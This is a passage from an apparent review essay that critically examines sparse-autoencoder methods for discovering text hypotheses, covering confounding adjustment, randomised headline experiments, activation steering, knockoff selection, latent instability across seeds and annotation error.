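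Each method works in the situation it was built for and fails in the other. At an imbalance of 0.20, removing means and reweighting scores 0.534, against 0.230 for plain lasso. Under reversal, interactions score 0.576 against 0.362, scoring higher in every run (p = 0.002, the lowest value the test can give with ten runs). But interactions do worse than plain lasso at all three levels of imbalance, even though their model is more general. To choose between them, a researcher therefore has to know in advance whether to expect a reversal.

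Plain lasso does no better than the random reference at an imbalance of 0.20 (0.230 against 0.228) or under reversal (0.362 against 0.381). Under reversal this is unavoidable, since the subtopics carry no information about the groups unless a method uses the period. At 0.20, each subtopic to be found has only 80 summaries, while six others have 320 each and separate the groups far better. Plain lasso is designed to select the best overall predictors, whether or not they concern social policy, the researcher's interest. Its low score therefore shows how much a researcher can gain by specifying where to look, and doesn't mean that it selected badly by its own standard.

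Despite its name, the imbalance test varies how strongly topic predicts group. No stratum becomes rare, because each social-policy topic makes up a sixth of the summaries at every ratio. Removing stratum means adjusts for the link between topic and group. At a ratio of 0.50, where the two are unrelated, this makes almost no difference to the score (0.406 against 0.394). At 0.20, it keeps the score at 0.378, while plain lasso falls to 0.230.

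Reweighting adds a further 0.13 to 0.18 at every ratio, this time because it favours the topics the researcher named. The three topics in government and the economy have no covariates, so they form a single stratum of 1,200 summaries, while each of the three social-policy topics has its own stratum of 400. Giving the four strata equal weight raises social policy's share of the total from half to three-quarters. The test therefore provides little evidence about strata that are actually small.

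The scores are also limited because Xu and colleagues chose the autoencoder's size by how well the hypotheses matched the planted answers on validation data, which is impossible with real texts. Under reversal, the score for the method with interactions may be too low, because finding any of the five subtopics that began in B counts as a miss, even though they reverse just as strongly as the five that began in A.

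### What prompting can and cannot find

The prompting rows show results for the simplest form of brainstorming, in which GPT-4.1 read 100 summaries from each group and proposed the required number of hypotheses. In one version, each summary also included its covariate values, and GPT-4.1 was told to look for patterns that were strong either overall or within a stratum.

Prompting with covariates scored higher than plain lasso only at an imbalance of 0.50, and the difference (0.410 against 0.394) is effectively a tie because scores varied by more than 0.1 between runs. GPT-4.1 also rated the phrases from plain lasso as closer in meaning to the planted ones (0.557 against 0.330). At an imbalance of 0.20, both kinds of prompting scored below 0.1, well under the random reference. At this imbalance, a sample of 100 summaries from A contains only about seven on each social-policy topic, and the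 contrast between government bills in A and social-policy bills in B is much easier to notice. Using fewer summaries or the newer GPT-5.4 did not consistently change the results.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the gains come from modelling the covariates statistically, not from showing them to a language model. The experiment supports this for a single prompt that mixes all the strata, but it doesn't rule out the simpler approach of writing a separate prompt for each stratum. In the imbalance test, the health summaries in A are all about one subtopic and those in B are all about another. Anyone with the covariates and the outcomes could select the health summaries and show a language model ten from each group. The ideal reference did this and scored between 0.68 and 0.71, higher than any method based on latents.

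In this test, brainstorming one stratum at a time would have found the planted differences better than a sparse autoencoder. The test makes this easy because each social-policy stratum contains just one difference. Real speeches on health care differ between the parties in many ways, and a handful of examples would reveal only the most obvious. Even so, prompting by stratum takes little effort, and claims about what brainstorming misses should include it as a comparison.

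### Ratings of real hypotheses

Xu and colleagues also compared plain lasso with the reweighted method on two real datasets, taking ten hypotheses from each method on each dataset. The first was the speeches from the 109th Congress, where the covariate was a language model's label for whether an excerpt discussed policy substantively or only covered procedure. The second was about 10,000 segments of mathematics lessons, each around seven and a half minutes long. For the lessons, the outcome was trained observers' rating of how well the teacher dealt with pupils' errors, and the covariate was how well the teacher managed behaviour.

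Most hypotheses appeared in similar form on both lists. Each method had only two unique hypotheses on Congress and three on the lessons. Two researchers for each dataset rated each hypothesis for helpfulness from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced it.

| Mean helpfulness of unique hypotheses | Plain lasso | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Congress (2 per method) | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Mathematics lessons (3 per method) | 2.33 | 3.00 |
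| Both | 2.50 | 3.10 |

Each overall mean is based on ten ratings, so the difference between 2.50 and 3.10 is six points in total. One rater scoring five hypotheses one point higher would account for most of it. Xu and colleagues report no significance test for these ratings and no ratings for the hypotheses that both methods found.

The hypotheses unique to each method do differ in subject for the lessons. Those from plain lasso were about teachers giving logistical instructions and enforcing compliance. Those from the reweighted method included teachers checking on individual pupils, which was 20.6 percentage points more common in the better-rated segments, and asking pupils to explain concepts to each other, which was 6.6 points more common. Its third unique hypothesis was about long discussions of units of weight, which were almost equally common in both groups (a 0.6-point difference).

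On the Congress data, the adjustment did not remove the problem that motivated it. The reweighted list still contains hypotheses about unanimous-consent requests, committee hearings and the scheduling of votes. For unanimous-consent requests, the gap between the parties is slightly larger than in plain lasso's version (7.4 points against 6.9). Subtracting stratum means removes the difference between procedural and policy excerpts, but Republicans and Democrats also say different things within the procedural ones, because only one party sets the timetable. Reweighting may make this worse. If procedural excerpts are the smaller stratum, which seems likely, it gives them more influence. Dropping the procedural excerpts would be simpler and more effective for a researcher interested only in policy.

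The two hypotheses that only the reweighted method found in the Congress data concern border security and favourable economic statistics. The plain lasso of Movva and colleagues had already produced significant hypotheses about illegal immigration and economic growth, in a list of 20 hypotheses instead of ten. So neither hypothesis clearly shows that the standard selection misses a subject, and lengthening the list may work as well as adjusting the selection.

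Both methods depend on the researcher naming the right covariates, because neither can discover an unknown confounder. If the covariates divide the texts too finely, some strata will have too few texts for any comparison. A covariate such as age or income has to be divided into bands first. Xu and colleagues recommend looking at the statistics for each stratum where possible. For a finished list of hypotheses, this takes little extra work because the annotations already exist, and separate scores for each stratum would reveal a case like the one about dates. But this check can only remove or correct hypotheses already on the list. To find a predictor that was left out in favor of stronger ones, the researcher has to change the selection itself.

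## Testing whether a predictor is a cause

Even a carefully adjusted association doesn't show whether adding surprise to a headline would bring it more clicks. The strength of the evidence for that depends on how the headlines and clicks were produced. The evidence is weakest when people published whatever they liked, and stronger when a site showed visitors different versions at random. Some researchers now go further and have a language model write versions that differ in one chosen latent.

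### Thumbnails on YouTube

In a 2025 analysis, a researcher looked for latents associated with high view counts on YouTube. The autoencoder was trained on embeddings of 1.28 million general photographs from CLIP, a model for images and captions. The researcher ran it on 524,288 video thumbnails. For each of 952 latents, the researcher took the 400 thumbnails that activated it most, set one aside, and computed the median views of the other 399 videos. One latent, apparently for food dips, had a median of 38,685 views, compared with 5,918 for the whole dataset.

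Chance is not a plausible explanation. The researcher took the 100 latents with the highest medians and looked at the 100 thumbnails set aside for them. None of a million random draws of 100 videos had a median as high as that of the videos with these thumbnails.

But the picture itself may have had no effect. A thumbnail of a dip usually belongs to a video about food, and people may find recipes by searching, regardless of the thumbnail. Cooking channels may also have more subscribers. Older videos have had longer to collect views, and titles, lengths and YouTube's recommendations could differ. The ten latents with the lowest medians all responded to sporting events, and the researcher suspected that many of these videos were unedited recordings uploaded as an archive.

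Comparing videos from a single channel removes one of these explanations. Among 329 videos by MrBeast, the most subscribed channel at the time, those whose thumbnails activated a "prison" latent averaged 248 million views, compared with 115 million for the channel as a whole. The check on unused videos was much weaker here, since random draws did as well 7.3% of the time. The researcher also left out latents associated with low views because they mostly tracked the upload date. A video with a prison in its thumbnail is presumably about a prison, so the topic may have attracted viewers rather than the thumbnail. Separating the two effects would require showing different thumbnails for the same video.

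### Randomised headlines

Upworthy did this with headlines, one experiment at a time. Except in the months when randomisation was faulty, visitors who got different packages differed only by chance, so a reliable difference in click rates is an effect of the package. The faulty randomisation seems to have had little effect on published findings. Matias (2024) reports that seven teams with causal findings from the archive repeated their analyses without the doubtful experiments, and no finding changed materially.

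However, averaging over many pairs in which only one headline expresses surprise gives the effect of surprise plus the effects of all the other properties that tended to come with it. Adding more pairs makes the estimate of this sum more precise but doesn't separate its parts. The joint regression removes some of the other properties' effects, but only for properties that are among the other 19 hypotheses, and only as well as the annotations measure them.

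The image is one such property, because packages for the same article could have different images. Matias and colleagues could not include the images in the archive, but they recorded an identifier for each, so researchers can limit the comparison to headlines that appeared with the same image. Movva and colleagues do not mention matching headlines by image. This matters most for the hypothesis with the largest separation score (0.26), that headlines do better when they mention photographs or other images. An editor who wrote "look at this photo" may well have chosen a more striking photo to go with it. Repeating the test on pairs with a shared image would settle whether the photo explains the difference, though the sample would be smaller.

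Keeping only the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates also makes luck a large factor. The average package had about 3,570 showings. If five headlines each had that many showings and a true click rate of 1.5%, the highest and lowest observed rates would still differ by about 0.47 percentage points on average. This adds noise to the outcome but doesn't create false hypotheses, since surprise is equally likely to be in the lucky headline and the unlucky one.

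If a property does have an effect, comparing only the best and worst headlines exaggerates how often headlines with that property win. Suppose half of all headlines express surprise, and surprise raises a headline's click rate by 0.3 times the usual standard deviation between headlines. If we pick two headlines at random and only one expresses surprise, that one wins about 58% of the time. If we instead pick the best and worst of five, the one expressing surprise wins about two-thirds of the time. The exaggeration grows with the number of headlines in the experiment. Chartbeat, which sells headline-testing tools, reports a similar pattern among its customers, with the winner of a five-headline test typically getting over 50% more clicks than an average headline and the winner of a two-headline test about 23% more.

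The separation scores for headlines therefore don't estimate how many clicks an editor would gain. Banerjee and Urminsky's method, which models the differences in click rates within each experiment, is better for that purpose. Even those differences understate the effect on people who saw the headline, because the site sometimes put the package at the bottom of the page, which many visitors never reached. Upworthy's editors also had no control group and tested only headlines they considered promising, so the archive can't show the effect of a style that none of them would have tried.

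### Raising one latent while a model writes

Ideally, an experimenter would compare two texts that differ only in surprise. The latents of HypotheSAEs can't produce such texts directly, because they are computed from an embedding, and there is no simple way to turn a changed embedding back into a headline. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) instead uses autoencoders trained on the internal activations of language models that write text. The method chooses a latent that predicts an outcome, increases it while the model writes, and estimates how the resulting change in the text affects readers.

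Feldman and colleagues used three sets of texts with two-way outcomes: whether comments at Californian council meetings were civil, which party a political advertisement was for, and whether Reddit comments were hostile or supportive towards an out-group. They kept the 16 to 256 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty. They ranked latents by how consistently they had large coefficients, read existing descriptions of them, and chose by hand the ones that seemed worth testing. This selection step is similar to the one in HypotheSAEs.

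They then asked a language model to reply to a text, for example as another member of the council. Let $a$ be the model's activations at one token in one layer, and $\lVert a \rVert$ their overall length. At every token, the method raises the activation of the chosen latent $j$ to

$$z'_j = z_j + \alpha \lVert a \rVert ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The decoder turns the changed latents back into activations, and the method adds back the part of $a$ that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that nothing else is lost. Most terms then cancel, which leaves

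$$a' = a + \alpha \lVert a \rVert\, d_j ,$$

where $d_j$ is the latent's decoder direction. Steering a latent therefore just pushes the activations in a fixed direction. Because the push is proportional to $\lVert a \rVert$, the same $\alpha$ has a comparable strength in different layers and models.

One example used a latent for insults in a Qwen model. A simulated council member replied to a resident who had called for a ban on leaf blowers. With $\alpha = 0$, the council member agreed. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the reply was still polite but opposed the ban. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it called the resident's advocacy irrelevant and mocked the "leaf blower" fiasco. The change in position could be ordinary variation between replies, but it illustrates the main difficulty, which is that readers who dislike the insulting reply may be reacting to its position on leaf blowers rather than to the insults.

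### Choosing a latent that responds to steering

Raising a latent doesn't guarantee that the finished text contains more of the concept. Feldman and colleagues measured a text's intensity as the average cosine similarity between the model's activations and the direction $d_j$, which is high when the two point the same way. They then fitted a straight line to the mean intensity at each $\alpha$ and computed

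$$I^* = \frac{|\text{slope}| \times \text{range of intensity}}{\text{mean absolute error of the line}} .$$

A latent scores well if intensity rises steeply and steadily with $\alpha$, and badly if intensity stays flat at first and then jumps, because a researcher can't easily use such a latent to produce a moderate intensity. A second language model rated each text's coherence from 0 to 3, ignoring rudeness and tone. The combined score is $I^*$ multiplied by the average coherence. Each cell below gives the intensity score, coherence and combined score.

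| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.44 / 2.59 / 1.16 | 1.71 / 2.41 / 4.20 | 0.92 / 2.51 / 2.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 / 2.33 / 1.91 | 1.47 / 2.29 / 3.38 | 0.80 / 2.54 / 1.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.37 / 2.51 / 0.94 | 1.71 / 2.25 / 3.96 | 1.45 / 2.43 / 3.27 |

Middle layers did best in all three models, entirely because intensity responded better there. Coherence was slightly lower there than in other layers. Feldman and colleagues do not establish why intensity responds this way. The score also evaluates a latent by its own direction, so it doesn't test whether people would find the text more insulting. An easy check would be to have a language model annotate the steered texts for insults, as HypotheSAEs does for its descriptions.

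Such checks matter because a latent's ability to predict an outcome is a poor guide to the effect of changing the latent. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) studied this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, using four combinations of model and autoencoder. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured whether the outcome, the model's probability of giving a certain answer, rose or fell. A regression fitted to ordinary prompts predicted the direction correctly in only 17–35% of the cases where the probability changed. The gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the activations, was right in 91–97%. The regression probably did worse than chance partly because it used only the last token, so it predicted no change for a latent that was active only on earlier ones.

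In one example, chosen afterwards as an illustration, Gemma completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that ranked first in an observational analysis hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one that ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Gradients could therefore help researchers choose latents that change what a model writes. They don't help predict how people will respond to the text, because researchers can't compute the gradient of a person's response.

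### Controlling for everything else that changed

Let $T$ be 1 for texts with a high intensity of the concept and 0 for texts with a low intensity, and let $Y$ be the readers' response. If steering towards insults also changes the text's position on leaf blowers, the difference in average $Y$ between the two groups combines the effects of the insults and the position. The obvious remedy is to compare texts that are alike in everything else, as measured by an embedding $X$.

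This fails because a good embedding also records the insults. Two texts with the same embedding are either both insulting or both polite, so

$$P(T = 1 \mid X) \in \{0, 1\},$$

and there is never an insulting text to compare with a polite one. Statisticians call this a violation of overlap, or positivity. A cruder embedding restores the overlap but may no longer record the position on leaf blowers.

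The same trade-off arises when the text is a background variable and the treatment is something else, such as the device on which people read an article. Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, simulated treatments and outcomes for real newsgroup posts, with a true effect of 2. In one test, the confounder was whether a post was about computers. The error was 0.153 with no adjustment and 0.187 after adjusting for a full embedding. Matching posts on a small set of latents that predicted the treatment cut the error to 0.031, but only 15% of the treated posts had a usable match. Only 0.3% had one when posts were matched on all the latents. Results were mixed when a text could have several confounding topics at once, as most real texts do.

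Feldman and colleagues keep the embedding but try to remove the treatment from it, which they call residualisation. After rotating the embedding with PCA, they predict each of its numbers $x_j$ from $T$ and keep only the remainder,

$$\tilde{x}_j = x_j - \hat{x}_j ,$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the prediction. Since $T$ has only two values, this amounts to subtracting the average of the insulting texts from each insulting text, and the average of the polite texts from each polite one. A simpler version drops the first PCA component, where most of the information about $T$ turned out to be. They prove that the remaining bias is at most $2L\delta$. Here $\delta$ limits how far the two groups still differ in other respects after the adjustment, and $L$ is how strongly readers react to such differences. Nobody can observe $\delta$ directly, so the bound doesn't tell a researcher how large the bias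 is in a given study.

Subtracting each group's average from the controls is a serious reason to worry about $\delta$, because it removes more than the insults. Suppose 60% of the insulting replies oppose the leaf blower ban, but only 20% of the polite ones do. The subtraction also removes this 40-point difference from the controls. In an ordinary linear regression, if the controls have the same average in both groups, the estimated effect of $T$ is just the difference in average outcomes, as it would be with no controls. So even if readers reacted only to a reply's position on the ban, the method could attribute their reaction to the insults. Feldman and colleagues use a more flexible method than linear regression, but it also can't easily recover a difference that the adjustment has removed.

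### The simulation results

To test the method, Feldman and colleagues steered replies to 300 texts from each dataset at 25 strengths for each of 81 combinations of dataset, model, layer and latent, producing 607,500 replies. After removing incoherent replies, they compared the fifth with the highest measured intensity to the fifth with the lowest. They kept a source text only if it had replies in both groups, so that the groups could not differ simply because they answered different texts.

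The tests were semi-synthetic because a model wrote the steered texts but a formula generated the readers' responses, with a true average effect of 5. The table gives the average size of the error in the estimated effect for latents with a combined score above 0.5.

| Model | Full embedding | Each dimension residualised | First component dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.25 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
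| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.89 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.08 | 1.58 | 1.13 |

Controlling for the full embedding gave errors of around 80% of the true effect, so the overlap problem is severe in practice. Residualisation reduced the errors to between 20% and 32%. Dropping the first component did slightly better on average than residualising each dimension, and it was also safer. For latents that responded poorly to steering, residualising each dimension gave smaller errors with Gemma and Llama, but with Qwen its average error was 379, compared with 0.8 for dropping the first component.

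These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because the formula computed the simulated readers' responses from the residualised embeddings. The readers therefore reacted only to what was left after the subtraction, so a 40-point difference in position like the one described above could not affect them. A plain difference in averages might also have done well on this test, but Feldman and colleagues do not report one. A harder test would compute the responses from the original embeddings, or from annotations of properties such as the position on leaf blowers.

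### Experiments with people

Feldman and colleagues propose showing steered texts to randomly assigned respondents but have not yet done so. A search found no study that tested a hypothesis from HypotheSAEs in a new randomised experiment with people. The held-out headline pairs are the closest to such an experiment, but they come from the same archive and editors as the training pairs.

The closest experiment used hypotheses from language-model agents instead of an autoencoder. Working with a large consumer brand, Sengupta and colleagues tested the agents' hypotheses about what makes people sign up through a form. They report a 344% increase in sign-ups (p below 10⁻⁶) and describe the experiment as the first such test of hypotheses generated by language models. Chance is very unlikely to explain the increase, but its practical size is hard to judge without the starting rate, since a rise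 from 0.1% to 0.44% and a rise from 10% to 44% are both increases of about 344%. The result suggests that machine-generated hypotheses can lead to changes that work, but it doesn't show whether hypotheses from an autoencoder would do as well.

*Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (Mencattini et al., 2026) uses sparse autoencoders in a similar way on an ecological experiment, the only real randomised trial where this has been done. It looks for latents that a known treatment changed, so the latents describe the treatment's effects. A test of the surprise hypothesis instead needs surprise to be the treatment.

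Researchers could run such a test without steering. A language model could rewrite each headline to add surprise and change as little else as possible. A second model could annotate both versions for the other 19 hypotheses, so that researchers could discard pairs that differ in more than surprise. A site would then show each visitor one version at random, with the same image for both. The main obstacle is traffic, because detecting an increase in click rate from 1.5% to 1.575% with 80% power takes about 420,000 visitors per version. At Upworthy's average traffic per package, the test would need about 120 pairs of headlines, or more if surprise helps some stories and hurts others.

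## Chance findings, unstable latents and annotation errors

An experiment of that size is worth running only if the association behind it is real. A hypothesis can pass the held-out test by chance, or because the language model annotating the texts makes errors that correlate with the outcome. Even when the associations are real, which ones make the list may depend on the autoencoder's random initialization.

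### How many hypotheses pass by luck

Movva and colleagues tested 60 hypotheses on headlines, Yelp reviews and speeches, each at a threshold of 0.0025. If none of the 60 had anything to do with its outcome, the expected number of passes would be

$$60 \times 0.0025 = 0.15,$$

and the chance of even one would be about 14%. In fact, 45 passed. The looser default in the public code would double the expected number to 0.3, which is still tiny. Luck could account for an odd hypothesis on the list, but not for the list.

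This arithmetic holds only if the held-out texts were not used to choose the hypotheses. Suppose none of the Congress autoencoder's 4,096 latents predicted party. In a test of all of them on the speeches used for selection, about ten would have p-values below 0.0025 by chance. The lasso would tend to select those latents, so half of a list of 20 could look significant. On fresh speeches, each of the ten would have only a 0.25% chance of passing, like any other useless hypothesis.

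Held-out tests also become less reliable when researchers reuse the same texts. Someone who runs the pipeline with ten different settings and tests every list on the same held-out texts makes 200 tests. The chance of at least one false positive is then up to 39%, even though each list separately meets the Bonferroni threshold. Rewording a hypothesis that narrowly failed and testing it again also raises the chance of a false positive. Researchers can avoid this problem by making all such choices on the validation texts and using the held-out set only once.

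The texts also have to be independent evidence, which is doubtful for speeches in Congress. Congress has 535 voting members, so 12,000 held-out excerpts average about 22 per member, all labeled with that member's party. A senator who often mentions a local air base can make air bases look like a marker of that senator's party. Splitting the data by speech doesn't prevent this, because the same senator can appear in both the training and the held-out excerpts.

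Suppose members differ moderately in how often they raise a subject, with a correlation of 0.05 between two excerpts by the same member. An ordinary regression then gives standard errors that are too small by a factor of about 1.4. A useless hypothesis would pass at the 0.0025 threshold about 3.5% of the time, and more often if the lasso selected it because of the same speakers. To draw conclusions about the parties, and not just about these 535 people, a study should keep each speaker's excerpts on one side of the split and use standard errors that allow for repeated speakers.

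### Fake copies of latents

A stricter selection step could remove useless latents before a language model describes them. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) selects latents using model-X knockoffs, an existing statistical method. This method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the selected latents. The Bonferroni correction is stricter because it limits the chance of any false finding.

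The method gives every latent a knockoff copy, a column of made-up activations with the same correlations to the other latents as the original has. Nothing about the outcome goes into making the copies, so a copy can't add any information about the outcome to what the real latents already provide. If the activations $Z$, with their averages subtracted, follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the copies are

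$$\tilde{Z} = Z(I - \Sigma^{-1}S) + UC, \qquad C^\top C = 2S - S\Sigma^{-1}S,$$

where $U$ is random noise and the diagonal matrix $S$ sets how far the copies differ from the originals.

A lasso then receives the originals and the copies together. For each latent $j$, the method compares the sizes of the two coefficients:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j| .$$

A useless latent is interchangeable with its copy, so its $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents at or below $-t$ is therefore a fair estimate of how many useless ones are at or above $t$. The method selects every latent with $W_j \ge t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

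$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q ,$$

where $q$ is the false discovery rate that the researcher will accept.

Enkhbayar tried this on an autoencoder trained on the internal activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The outcome was whether each of 4,096 sentences from film reviews was positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 of the autoencoder's 32,768 latents with the highest average activation. Setting $q = 0.1$ selected 129 of them (25.2%). The formula implies that at most 11 latents had a $W_j$ equally far below zero.

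A weak but real predictor could easily be among the 75% of latents that the method didn't select, because the method controls errors only among those it selects. Enkhbayar's conclusion that the unselected latents are noise or spurious therefore doesn't follow. The error guarantee also requires realistic copies of the latents. Many activations are exactly zero, which almost never happens in a normal distribution, so a lasso might treat a latent and its copy differently even if neither matters. The result comes from a single random draw of copies, and Enkhbayar reports accuracy only on the training sentences.

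Knockoffs could still be useful in HypotheSAEs, where the researcher decides in advance to keep 20 latents, because they would set that number from the data. The headline dataset, with 288 latents and 8,800 training pairs, seems large enough to estimate the correlations. But the held-out test already guards against chance findings, and it also tests the description, which knockoffs can't do. Knockoffs would be most useful for a dataset that is too small to spare a decent held-out set but still has clearly more texts than latents.

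### Training again with another seed

A number called the seed determines the random weights an autoencoder starts training with. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and compared the resulting latents. They matched the latents of two networks one to one to maximize the average similarity between paired directions. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

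Two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each, trained on activations from Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. Larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The proportion of latents unique to one autoencoder fell only slowly as more were trained. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had good descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases.

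Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 activations and measured how often each latent reappeared across runs. Their matching rule was looser and compared only decoder directions. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%.

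The unstable latents were active less often and mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them harmed the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Together, though, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the networks often divide up the same region differently, just as a map's axes can be north and east or northeast and northwest. In headlines, one run might have latents for anger and for humor, and another for mockery and for anger without jokes. The two lists of hypotheses would look different but predict clicks about equally well.

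Agreement depends heavily on the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) varied $k$, the number of latents active at once. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data and compared each network with one trained on 500 million tokens. Both studies used language model activations. The closest evidence for HypotheSAEs comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), who all worked on HypotheSAEs too. They trained autoencoders on embeddings of whole texts, but varied the number of latents or the training texts instead of the seed.

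| Study | Trained on | What changed | Latents that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | token activations | seed, 32,768 latents | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | token activations | seed, 131,000 latents | 30% |
| Lim and colleagues | token activations | seed, $k = 64$ | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | token activations | seed, $k = 128$ | 56% |
| Lim and colleagues | token activations | seed, $k = 256$ | 3% |
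| Ghosh and colleagues | token activations | 5 million tokens against 500 million | 2% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | token activations | 50 million tokens against 500 million | 29% |
| Peng, Kleinberg and Garg | text embeddings | 4,096 latents against five larger sizes | about 70% |
| Peng, Kleinberg and Garg | text embeddings | training texts | 26–59% |

The rules for a match differ between studies, so only rows from the same study are strictly comparable. The 3% is partly due to dead latents. With $k = 256$, only a fifth of the latents were active often enough for Lim and colleagues to analyze, but even among those, only about 16% were stable.

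HypotheSAEs uses small networks and a $k$ of 32 or less, both of which are associated with more agreement. It also works on text embeddings, where 70% of latents reappeared when the network's size changed, although a larger network offers more chances of a match. But it may have too little data. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg had 90 million texts, while the headline autoencoders had about 14,000, or roughly 55 headlines per latent for the network with 256 latents. Even the smallest training run of Ghosh and colleagues had about 300 tokens per latent, if the network had 16,000 latents like the main one in their study. HypotheSAEs is trained on the same texts many times, but this does not increase the number of distinct texts.

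None of these studies retrained an autoencoder on the same text embeddings with a new seed, so we don't know how often the same hypotheses would recur, which matters most here. Researchers could easily measure this by running HypotheSAEs on the headlines ten times, with a new seed each time, and counting how often each hypothesis recurs in similar words.

Lim and colleagues offer a way to predict which latents are stable from only one run. Their logistic regression used six statistics of a single network and achieved an AUC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours. Latents in crowded regions were more stable, contrary to what the researchers expected. It is unknown whether this works for a network with 256 latents.

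### Partly random autoencoders

Latents can also look meaningful when the network has learned little. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds of autoencoder recovered almost none, despite explaining about 67% of the variation. The fourth, TopK, which HypotheSAEs uses, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%. All four found mainly the most common features. A rare property of headlines might therefore never get its own latent, however strongly it affects clicks.

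They then trained autoencoders on activations from two language models while keeping part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. In the "frozen decoder" version, the latents' directions stayed random. In the "soft-frozen" version, each direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In the "frozen encoder" version, the weights that determine which texts activate a latent stayed random, and only the thresholds and the decoder were trained.

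The partly random networks scored close to the fully trained ones. Descriptions of their latents scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the fully trained networks. Their latents detected known concepts with an accuracy of 0.69 against 0.72, and edits to a model's factual answers scored 0.73 against 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures aren't enough to establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

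The near-ties come mostly from the soft-frozen version, which is only partly random. Its encoder is free to learn, and a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36% of its squared length in a newly learned direction. The frozen encoder is the more relevant comparison for finding hypotheses, because the lasso uses only the activations. The gap was larger in that comparison, with only about 30% of latents getting a description score above 0.7. These networks also had at least 73,728 latents, so some would match almost any concept by chance, and a network with 256 latents would have far fewer such matches.

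The same test would fill the gap in the ablations of HypotheSAEs. Someone could freeze a random encoder, train the rest of the autoencoder on the headline embeddings, and run the remaining steps as usual. If that produced nearly 15 significant hypotheses, the results would be due to the lasso, the language model and the held-out test rather than what the autoencoder learned.

### What the held-out test leaves open

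Any single hypothesis can be defended against these objections because the final test doesn't use the autoencoder. If surprise predicts clicks on new headlines, it doesn't matter whether the idea came from a stable latent, a random one or a source other than the autoencoder.

The reply doesn't cover the list as a whole. A different run might have listed other hypotheses, so a hypothesis's absence from the list is only weak evidence against it. HypotheSAEs missed complaints about waiting times on Yelp, but another seed might have found them. The count of 45 significant hypotheses out of 60 also has no range across seeds, so a lead of one or two hypotheses over another method on a single dataset would mean little, though the lead of 21 over NLParam looks large enough to trust. A hypothesis that appears in two lists can also be significant in only one of them, because the joint regression tests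 it alongside the other 19 in each list.

Pooling latents from several runs would help with instability. Gerasimov and colleagues combined latents from many networks, removed near-duplicates, and built a new network from those that recurred most. This network was more stable and reconstructed the activations about as well. HypotheSAEs already pools latents from two networks for the headlines, and it could pool latents from ten seeds before the lasso. The final list would still have 20 hypotheses, so the significance threshold would stay at 0.0025. Testing ten separate lists would mean up to 200 hypotheses and a threshold of 0.00025.

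A latent that appears in only one run out of ten may still suggest a true hypothesis, so someone looking for new predictors should pool the latents from all runs and test them on held-out data. Latents that recur across runs are the better choice when the goal is a list that others can reproduce.

### When the annotator makes mistakes

The held-out test depends on GPT-4o-mini's yes-or-no answers. If its mistakes are unrelated to the outcome, they make a hypothesis look weaker than it is. Suppose 80% of the headlines it marks for surprise express surprise, as do 5% of the rest. The measured separation is then 0.75 times the true one (0.80 − 0.05), so a true separation of 0.16 shrinks to 0.12. Testing more headlines doesn't correct this bias. In *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024) prove that for a broad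 class of regressions on machine-generated variables, the usual confidence intervals have about the right width but the wrong centre.

They also show that this can matter a lot even when the annotator is accurate. A language model trained on thousands of human judgements had marked which job advertisements offered remote work. In regressions of wages on those marks, remote jobs paid more in many occupations, but most of the estimates fell outside the corrected confidence intervals.

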